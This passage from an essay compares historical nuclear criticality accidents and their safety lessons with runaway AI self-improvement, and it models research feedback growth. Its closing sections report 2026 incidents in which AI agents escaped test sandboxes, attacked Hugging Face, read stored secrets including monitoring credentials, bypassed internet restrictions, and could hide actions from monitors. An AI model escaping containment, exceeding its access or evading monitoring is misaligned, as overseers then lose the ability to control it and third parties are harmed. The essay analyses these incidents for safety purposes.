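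On 23 July, staff cleaning a blocked evaporator dissolved a plug of uranium crystals. The solution was more than 200 times as concentrated as the limit for the tank. The staff drained it into bottles identical to those for used solvent and labelled the bottles correctly.

The next evening, an operator asked his supervisor whether he should wash some solvent. The supervisor said it wasn't necessary, but the operator went ahead, perhaps only because he wanted an empty bottle. He picked up a bottle of the concentrated solution by mistake and poured it into 41 litres of sodium carbonate in the tank. The bottle's label was later found on the floor near his cart.

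The tank went critical when the bottle was almost empty. There was a flash, and about a fifth of the solution splashed over the operator, the walls and the ceiling. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and a supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer, which had been holding the liquid in a hollow vortex. As the liquid settled into a more compact shape, the tank went critical again. Neither man noticed, because the alarm was still sounding from the first time. They learned of it only when their dose estimates, about 60 and 100 rad, came out much higher than expected.

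No regulator had visited the plant in the four months since it opened.

### Trapped solvent at Windscale, 1970

A plant at Windscale in north-west England recovered plutonium from scrap under two limits. Each batch contained about 300 grams of plutonium, roughly half the minimum critical mass, and staff diluted it to 6 or 7 grams per litre, a concentration too low to go critical in any quantity.

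A vacuum lifted each batch into a transfer vessel. The batch then drained to the next stage through a trap, a U-shaped pipe 7.6 metres deep that stopped contaminated liquid from flowing back.

The plant also used a kerosene-based solvent to extract plutonium, and some of the solvent had got into the transfer vessel. It was lighter than the plutonium solution, so it floated on top. It could not drain away, because 7.6 metres of solution in one arm of the trap would balance 10.3 metres of solvent in the other. About 39 litres of solvent built up, and it absorbed some plutonium from every batch that passed beneath it. Acid used for cleaning probably washed some of the plutonium out from time to time.

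By 24 August 1970, the solvent contained about 2.15 kilograms of plutonium at 55 grams per litre. The last batch probably added about 30 grams, a tenth of the plutonium it carried. As the batch poured in, the stream of weak solution down the middle of the vessel kept k below 1. When the pouring stopped, the solvent and solution stayed mixed for a few seconds, and that arrangement raised k just above 1. The reaction lasted less than ten seconds, and neither of the two people in the plant received more than about 2 rad.

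The state of the solvent showed that it had been there unnoticed for months, and perhaps for two years. Even after the accident, investigators did not know what was in the vessel and feared it might hold tens of kilograms of solid plutonium compounds. They cut a hole through the concrete roof, looked inside with a purpose-built fibre-optic device, and siphoned the liquid out in 2.5-litre portions. They used a transparent plastic model of the vessel to help work out how the layers had moved.

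Managers had regarded the trap as a safety feature, and it did control contamination, but without it the solvent would not have collected.

### Seven batches at Tokaimura, 1999

The JCO company at Tokaimura was preparing 16.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 18.8 per cent, for an experimental reactor. The limit at that enrichment was 2.4 kilograms a batch, so the job needed seven batches. The licensed procedure was to dissolve each batch in a special vessel and then store the solution in tall, narrow columns, where all seven batches together would be far below critical.

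JCO had departed from its licence before this job began. Under its own procedure, workers dissolved the powder in 10-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers then made a much more dangerous change of their own by pouring the solution into a precipitation tank 45 centimetres wide instead of the columns. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty than the columns, whose tap was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles.

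They poured in four batches on 29 September. After the second, the tank held more than the limit for a batch, but nothing happened. The next morning they added the fifth and sixth batches. At about 10:35, when they had poured in nearly all of the seventh, the tank went critical. It contained about 16.6 kilograms of uranium in 45 litres of solution, almost seven times the batch limit.

The licence stated that a criticality accident at the plant was not credible. JCO therefore had only ordinary radiation alarms, with no criticality alarm system, and had to borrow neutron detectors and expertise from nearby nuclear sites. The reaction continued for nearly 20 hours (a US training lesson, *Criticality Accident at Fuel Fabrication Plant*, gives the same figure). Water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Teams of three took turns to open the jacket's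 pipes from outside the building, with a limit of 10 rem for each worker. After 17 hours some of the water drained out and the power fell to about a quarter, but the reaction continued. The reaction stopped when the teams blew out the remaining water with argon, and they then added boric acid through a hose.

Two of the three workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. About 200 people who lived within 350 metres had to leave their homes. None of them received more than 2.5 rem.

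The International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the accident on "human error and serious breaches of safety principles", according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*. McLaughlin and colleagues spread the responsibility more widely. They note that people at every level of JCO had a weak understanding of criticality and that the company wanted to work more efficiently. They add that neither JCO nor the regulator had properly reviewed the procedures and equipment, because both believed an accident could not happen.

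### Experiments by hand

One of the best-known criticality deaths followed an experiment at Los Alamos in August 1945. The physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. His counters showed that one more brick would make the core supercritical. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. He received about 510 rem and died 28 days later.

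In May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it, using the tip of a screwdriver to hold up one edge, when the shell closed. He received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

Daghlian and Slotin deliberately brought the core so close to critical that a slip of the hand was enough to take it past that point. Remote control later protected experimenters from such mistakes. In April 1952, a Los Alamos team working by remote control stacked 11 uranium plates, which was too many. Two people had done the calculation independently and made the same error. The team would have seen the danger if they had plotted the counts from smaller stacks on a graph, as the rules required. Nobody received any radiation.

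### Several causes, but not always independent ones

McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 plant accidents had several causes, and that equipment failure was at most a minor one. Since no single failure caused any of the accidents, two protections seem at first to be enough. That would support the double-contingency principle, which requires that an accident take at least two unlikely and independent changes.

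In several of these accidents, however, a single change defeated two protections. At Windscale, the trapped solvent collected plutonium from many batches and held it at about eight times the intended concentration, which defeated the limits on both mass and concentration. At Tokaimura, the batch limit and the narrow columns were separate protections, but the workers bypassed both when they chose a more convenient tank. At Y-12, the belief that the vessels were empty was a reason not to check the level indicators, and it may also be why the operator at the drum saw only what he expected.

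A week before the accident at Wood River Junction, permission to use the wide tank removed one protection. After that, safety depended on the operator picking the right bottle from identical ones.

The Idaho accident of 1978 shows how neglect can disable a series of safeguards. The plant used aluminium nitrate solution to wash fission products out of a uranium-bearing solvent. If the solution was too weak, it would also remove uranium. Over about a month, a leaking water valve diluted the solution to roughly a tenth of its proper strength.

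The density alarm on the tank was broken. The plant's drawings showed a second alarm on the next tank, but nobody had installed it. The recorder that tracked the level in the first tank had run out of paper 18 days before the accident. Staff should have sampled the solution before each transfer, but their old copy of the procedure left this step out. About 10 kilograms of uranium built up in a column that normally held less than one. Heavy shielding protected the staff when the column went critical.

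The same weak maintenance and loss of experienced operators could undermine all of the many safeguards that existed on paper. Because the faults lasted for weeks, they could overlap.

An accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963 comes closer to the double failure that the principle describes. A supervisor recorded the uranium content of some waste as 18 grams per kilogram instead of 180. An operator later telephoned the laboratory for a measurement that should have exposed the error, but the laboratory gave him the result for a different vessel, which by coincidence was also about ten times too low. One vessel ended up with about 2,500 grams of uranium, more than six times the 400-gram limit for dissolving a batch.

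A list of accidents cannot show how often double contingency works, because when one safeguard fails and the other holds, there is no accident to record. The list does show that someone should check whether a single habit, belief or design change could remove both of a plant's supposedly independent protections.

### Correct calculations for the wrong conditions

According to an appendix to the standard ANSI/ANS-8.1, which DOE quotes, the few industrial accidents came from failure to anticipate conditions, and none resulted from a faulty calculation of k. McLaughlin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the plant accidents.

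A correct calculation can become unreliable if the equipment it describes later changes. At a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, two flat tanks collected used liquid from etching uranium fuel rods. According to the design calculations, the tanks would need more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235 to go critical. In May 1997, they went critical with about 17 kilograms.

Uranium had been settling at the bottom of the tanks for years and formed a crust. The tanks had also bulged, from a design thickness of 100 millimetres to as much as 132. The plant did not monitor either change. In 1996, staff had found a 5.5-kilogram deposit in another vessel on the same line, but they did not look for more. Bulging tanks are an equipment fault, as are the leaking valves at Y-12 and in Idaho, so McLaughlin and colleagues may understate the role of equipment. In all three cases, though, people had a chance to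 find the fault before the accident.

ISO's *Nuclear criticality safety analysis of a postulated criticality accident* (2009) warns engineers that any real accident will probably come from "a scenario not envisioned" or from someone breaking the rules.

A reliable AI multiplication factor would have the same limitation, because it would describe how a laboratory's research worked when someone measured it, with particular models, staff and review procedures. Suppose a laboratory measured a factor of 0.7 while people checked all AI-written code before it went into the next model. If the checks were slow and staff began to skip them, as the Tokaimura workers skipped the narrow columns, the measurement would no longer apply. Improvements could also build up unnoticed, as the plutonium did at Windscale, perhaps in a library of tools that AI agents wrote for one another.

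Many of McLaughlin and colleagues' lessons do not depend on k. They recommend putting important instructions and changes in writing, checking regularly for material where it should not be, designing equipment so that the safe way to work is also easy, and giving operators the authority to stop work. They also say nobody should go back in after an evacuation until experts understand what happened, except perhaps to save a life. The advice is general enough that *Historical DOE Review of Criticality Accidents* (2001), a post on NANOG's mailing list for internet network operators, recommended it to people with no connection to nuclear work.

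They also advise managers and regulators to encourage people to report their own mistakes. A 1968 accident at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, shows why. A sample suggested that a large tank held about 480 grams of plutonium, above its 400-gram limit. The shift supervisor tried to correct this himself. He had operators draw off a layer of solvent, which was unusually rich in plutonium, and pour it into a 60-litre vessel. The vessel went critical, and everyone evacuated. The supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back in and apparently tried to move or empty the vessel. It went critical again, and he died about a month later. The operator who had poured the solvent lost both legs and a hand.

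The supervisor's attempt to get back under a limit was far more dangerous than the original excess. Similarly, if staff expected punishment for exceeding a limit on AI research, they might split a project into smaller parts or move work to a system that nobody was measuring.

### Learning from accidents that people survived

Researchers could learn from criticality accidents because each did limited damage. According to NCSD, the people who died were within about a metre of the reaction, and those with serious but non-fatal exposures were within about five metres. The equipment usually survived, as did most of the witnesses. After the Y-12 accident, researchers at Oak Ridge recreated the conditions in an experiment to estimate the doses.

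After a fatal accident in April 1957, the Mayak plant set up an experiment to measure the critical sizes of its vessels. In January 1958, the experimenters finished a measurement and began draining the solution into small bottles, as the procedure required. They found this tedious, so three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour out the rest. Their bodies reflected neutrons, the liquid changed shape, and the vessel went critical. All three died within a week. A fourth experimenter, standing about 2.5 metres away, survived but later went blind.

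Knowledge also spread slowly. The 1989 edition of the review covered only eight plant accidents, all American or British. Twelve Soviet accidents became widely known only after Russian and American scientists began working together in the 1990s. Until then, each side had been learning the same lessons separately. Soviet plants had at first used wide vessels almost everywhere to maximise production, but had replaced more than 95 per cent of them by 1968.

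Experts still study past criticality accidents, although no plant has had one since 1999. About 100 experts met in July 2026 and discussed learning from experience, among other activities, according to *Discussing criticality safety challenges and advancements* (2026), a report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

AI developers have already had some small accidents they could learn from, such as the 2026 break-ins during hacking tests, but no research feedback loop is known to have passed 1.

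People disagree about whether AI would produce small, survivable accidents of that kind. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that run into limits, and in one of Burtsev's scenarios the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 before falling again. Episodes like these could give people time to study what happened and write better rules. Yudkowsky expected explosive progress above a threshold, which would leave little time for either. Ord expects fewer chances to learn if the jumps between models grow larger.

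A small accident is also useful only if people recognise it. In the first plant accident, at Mayak in 1953, an operator saw a vessel of plutonium solution foam and felt that it was hot. Neither he nor his colleague had any criticality training, and the building had no criticality alarm, so they carried on with their shift and told nobody. The plant began to investigate only when the operator fell ill two days later. A laboratory might have even less evidence that its AI multiplication factor had just passed 1, since progress just above the threshold at first looks much like progress just below it.

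A period without accidents is weak evidence that a process is safe. At Los Alamos, written rules had kept large plutonium tanks subcritical for more than seven years when a safety committee reviewed the area in late 1958. The laboratory already planned to replace the tanks with narrow pipes, and managers considered the rules good enough for the six to eight months this would take. About a month after the review, a tank went critical when an operator switched on its stirrer, and he died 36 hours later. The laboratory then installed the new equipment in about six weeks.

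## How much time remains after the limit is crossed

A plant that exceeds its subcritical limit still has a margin before k reaches 1. Once k passes 1, the time people have to act depends on how fast the reaction grows. Delayed neutrons, the small share that emerge seconds after a fission, can lengthen that time from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. A round of AI research takes months, so an AI laboratory should have much longer, unless the rounds become shorter or nobody notices that the threshold has passed.

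### A minute instead of a tenth of a second

Engineers describe the speed of a growing reaction by its period, the time in which power rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If every neutron emerged at once, the period would be the generation time divided by the amount by which k exceeds 1. For a k of 1.001 and a generation time of 0.0001 seconds, that is

0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1 seconds

Power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second, and no operator could respond in time.

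In uranium-235, however, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are delayed. When k is 1.001, the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, give a multiplication factor of only about 0.9945 by themselves. The reaction therefore can't grow without waiting for the delayed ones, and the period is roughly

(β − ρ) / (λ × ρ)

Here β is the share of neutrons that are delayed (0.0065), ρ is how far k exceeds 1 (0.001), and λ is the average decay rate of the nuclei that emit delayed neutrons (about 0.08 per second). The result is about 70 seconds. A fuller calculation, which treats the faster and slower delayed neutrons separately, gives about 55 seconds. After a quick initial rise of about a fifth, power grows by only 1 or 2 per cent a second.

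This protection disappears when k reaches about 1.0065, a state called prompt critical, because the prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone. The table uses the simple formula below that point and counts only prompt neutrons above it.

| k | Period |
|---|---|
| 1.0005 | 150 seconds |
| 1.001 | 70 seconds |
| 1.003 | 15 seconds |
| 1.005 | 4 seconds |
| 1.0065 | Prompt critical |
| 1.0075 | 0.1 seconds |
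| 1.01 | 0.03 seconds |

As the multiplication factor rises from 1.005 to 1.0075, the period shortens almost 40-fold. In a piece of metal, where a generation can last only a hundred-millionth of a second, the last two periods would be 10,000 times shorter. Plutonium-239 has fewer delayed neutrons than uranium-235, so they slow the reaction over a range less than half as wide.

The period can also shorten during an experiment. In November 1955, operators of EBR-1, an experimental reactor in Idaho, let the power rise with no coolant flowing. The period was 60 seconds at first but fell to 0.9 seconds as the fuel heated and bowed slightly inward, which raised k. Someone then mistakenly moved the slow, motor-driven control rods instead of triggering the fast shutdown, which followed within two seconds. Nearly half the core melted.

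### Why most accidental reactions stop by themselves

In most accidents, heat lowers k. McLaughlin and colleagues describe how the material expands, water boils away, and uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter. In solutions, fission also breaks up water molecules and forms tiny gas bubbles, which spread the uranium out.

The simplest model assumes that k falls in proportion to the energy released. If a piece of metal suddenly becomes prompt critical, the burst lasts until k is as far below the prompt-critical point as it was above it. Doubling the initial excess doubles the energy of the burst and quadruples its peak power. If k is still above 1 when the burst ends, the reaction continues at a lower power.

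A solution can also pulse, because k may pass 1 again once the bubbles have risen out and the liquid has cooled. Something similar happened at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow in February 1971, when a supervisor pumped water into a tank of fuel rods surrounded by beryllium. His team had calculated k only for an iron reflector, and he thought the tank was far from critical. Each burst boiled the water and splashed some of it out, which stopped the reaction until the pump refilled the tank. There were about 50 bursts in the five to seven minutes before the electricity was cut off. The supervisor and a visiting scientist ran out when they saw a blue glow, but by then each had received about 1,500 rem to the feet.

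The supervisor had also left out the neutron source, and leaving it out can make the first burst larger. In French experiments with uranium solutions, a source started the reaction as soon as k reached 1. Without one, k could climb past prompt critical before a stray neutron started the reaction. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore suggest putting a strong source inside some wide vessels that normally hold very weak solution.

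A reaction that stops itself can still cause damage afterwards. In 1962, experimenters in Idaho were testing how quickly power could rise in a small reactor without seriously damaging the core. Tests with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds had bent some fuel plates and melted a little fuel. In a test with a 3.2-millisecond period, the chain reaction grew and shut itself down almost exactly as predicted. About 15 milliseconds later, molten fuel turned the surrounding water to steam so violently that it destroyed the core, an outcome the earlier tests had given no sign of.

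### What a criticality alarm can do

The first burst may be over before anyone hears an alarm. Criticality alarms tell people to leave once an accident has started, so that they avoid the radiation from later bursts or from a reaction that continues at lower power.

Based on the French measurements, a burst of 10¹⁷ fissions in a cylinder of solution 30 centimetres wide would expose an unshielded person four metres away to about 200 roentgens, enough to cause radiation sickness. A second burst of the same size would double the exposure. The reaction at Tokaimura lasted nearly 20 hours, so leaving quickly mattered far more than it would have after a single burst.

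### How fast AI research would grow above 1

Burtsev calculates how quickly a small extra improvement would grow if the reproduction number for AI research, R, were above 1. Near the threshold, the growth rate is approximately

f × (R − 1) / (1 + f × R × τ)

Here τ is the cycle time, the delay before an improvement makes further research more productive. The rate f is how quickly the extra gain would fade without feedback. It is higher when research moves faster or when its difficulty increases faster.

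As R approaches 1, the growth rate approaches zero. At the start of Burtsev's baseline scenario, f is about one twelfth per year. If R were 1.2 and the cycle took six months, the extra gain would grow by about 1.6 per cent a year and double in about 44 years. Nobody could distinguish growth this slow from ordinary progress by looking at capability scores.

Faster research makes the gain grow faster, but only up to a limit of ln R divided by the cycle time. For R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, this is

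0.182 / 0.5 = 0.365 per year

The extra progress would then double in about 1.9 years. Adding staff or chips could not shorten this further unless it also raised R or shortened the cycle. Burtsev assumed the half-year cycle rather than measuring it, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| R | Shortest doubling time, six-month cycle | One-month cycle | One-week cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
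| 1.05 | 7.1 years | 14 months | 14 weeks |
| 1.2 | 1.9 years | 3.8 months | 3.8 weeks |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 1.7 months | 12 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 month | 1 week |

These figures are for the extra progress that feedback adds, not for total capability, and they assume that R stays constant.

Real AI research has both quick and slow routes from one improvement to the next, which makes something like prompt criticality possible. Suppose each improvement leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements after a week, through better tools, and another 0.4 after six months, through a new model. R is then 1.1, and gains double about every 68 weeks. If the quick route instead supplied 1.05 and the slow one 0.05, R would still be 1.1, but gains would double in less than 12 weeks. The quick route could sustain itself on its own, so waiting for new models would no longer slow growth much. A laboratory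 would need to measure the two routes separately to notice the change.

A feedback loop with R well above 1 could still give years of warning before the most rapid progress. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, R is 3.75 from the start, and AI takes four and a half years to reach AGI, then less than six months more to reach superintelligence. Waiting until AGI to respond would use up about nine tenths of the available time.

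### When growth could become infinite

Burtsev's growth limit depends on the cycle time, and so does Ord's theorem about the most extreme kind of growth. Ord models progress as a series of rounds, each with its own length and gain in capability. He proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

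Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Any number of rounds then fits into two years. Even if each round adds only one unit of capability, capability becomes infinite by the end of the second year.

Now suppose the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total grows without bound, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and capability at that date is finite however large the gain in each round.

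A falling doubling time is also not enough to make capability infinite in a finite time. If a laboratory released one model a year, and successive models were 2, 4 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors, the doubling time would fall from twelve months to six to three. Capability would grow extremely fast but would still be finite at every date. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.1, infinitely many doublings fit into just under 15 years because feedback is treated as continuous. That could not happen if each round of feedback took some minimum time.

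### What could shorten the cycle

AI could shorten its own development cycle by making training faster or by doing research that now takes people weeks. Laboratories could also rely more on improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, such as training an existing model further or changing the software around it. Ord describes feedback loops that range from seconds for redesigning this software to months for better pretraining and decades for new chip-making technology.

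In an early example that Ord discusses, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that ran on the computers they were making faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In practice, better chips require physical research, investment and manufacturing time, and faster thinking cannot remove all of these delays.

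Ord thinks the cycle is very unlikely to become arbitrarily short, because training runs and experiments need some minimum time. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of useful changes if the rest stayed the same. Once the cycle reached its minimum length, a constant percentage gain per round would produce steady exponential growth, which would level off as capability approached its own limit.

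If AI made research ten times as fast without further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follows. This seems practical because companies could work out much of this information from project dates, without knowing their AI multiplication factor.

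### How quickly companies reacted in 2026

Several containment failures in 2026 showed how long AI companies could take to notice a problem and stop it, though none involved runaway self-improvement.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

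OpenAI made the connection partly by chance. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials during their investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

OpenAI therefore took 12 days from the start of the main attack to trace it, but once one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. The agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the agents might have been able to interfere with that monitoring. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

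A 12-day delay would hardly matter for a research loop with an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle. With an R of 2 and a one-week cycle, gains could more than triple in that time.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work in stages under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

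OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

Soon afterwards, on 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Stopping it was far quicker than in July but still took several times longer than OpenAI's own rule allowed.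 The company then blocked the route in two independent ways, either of which would have been enough alone.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws and added further restrictions. The pause lasted 11 days. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that in an earlier review they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the reviewers had not checked the fix.

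Both cases involved something specific to detect, such as a stolen credential or a forbidden connection. If the AI multiplication factor passed 1, every improvement might be routine and authorised, and no outside victim would report it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would not apply, because there would be no alert to start the 30 minutes. A company would have to find the change in its records of how much each new model had helped to produce the next. With six-month cycles, even three comparisons would take a year and a half.
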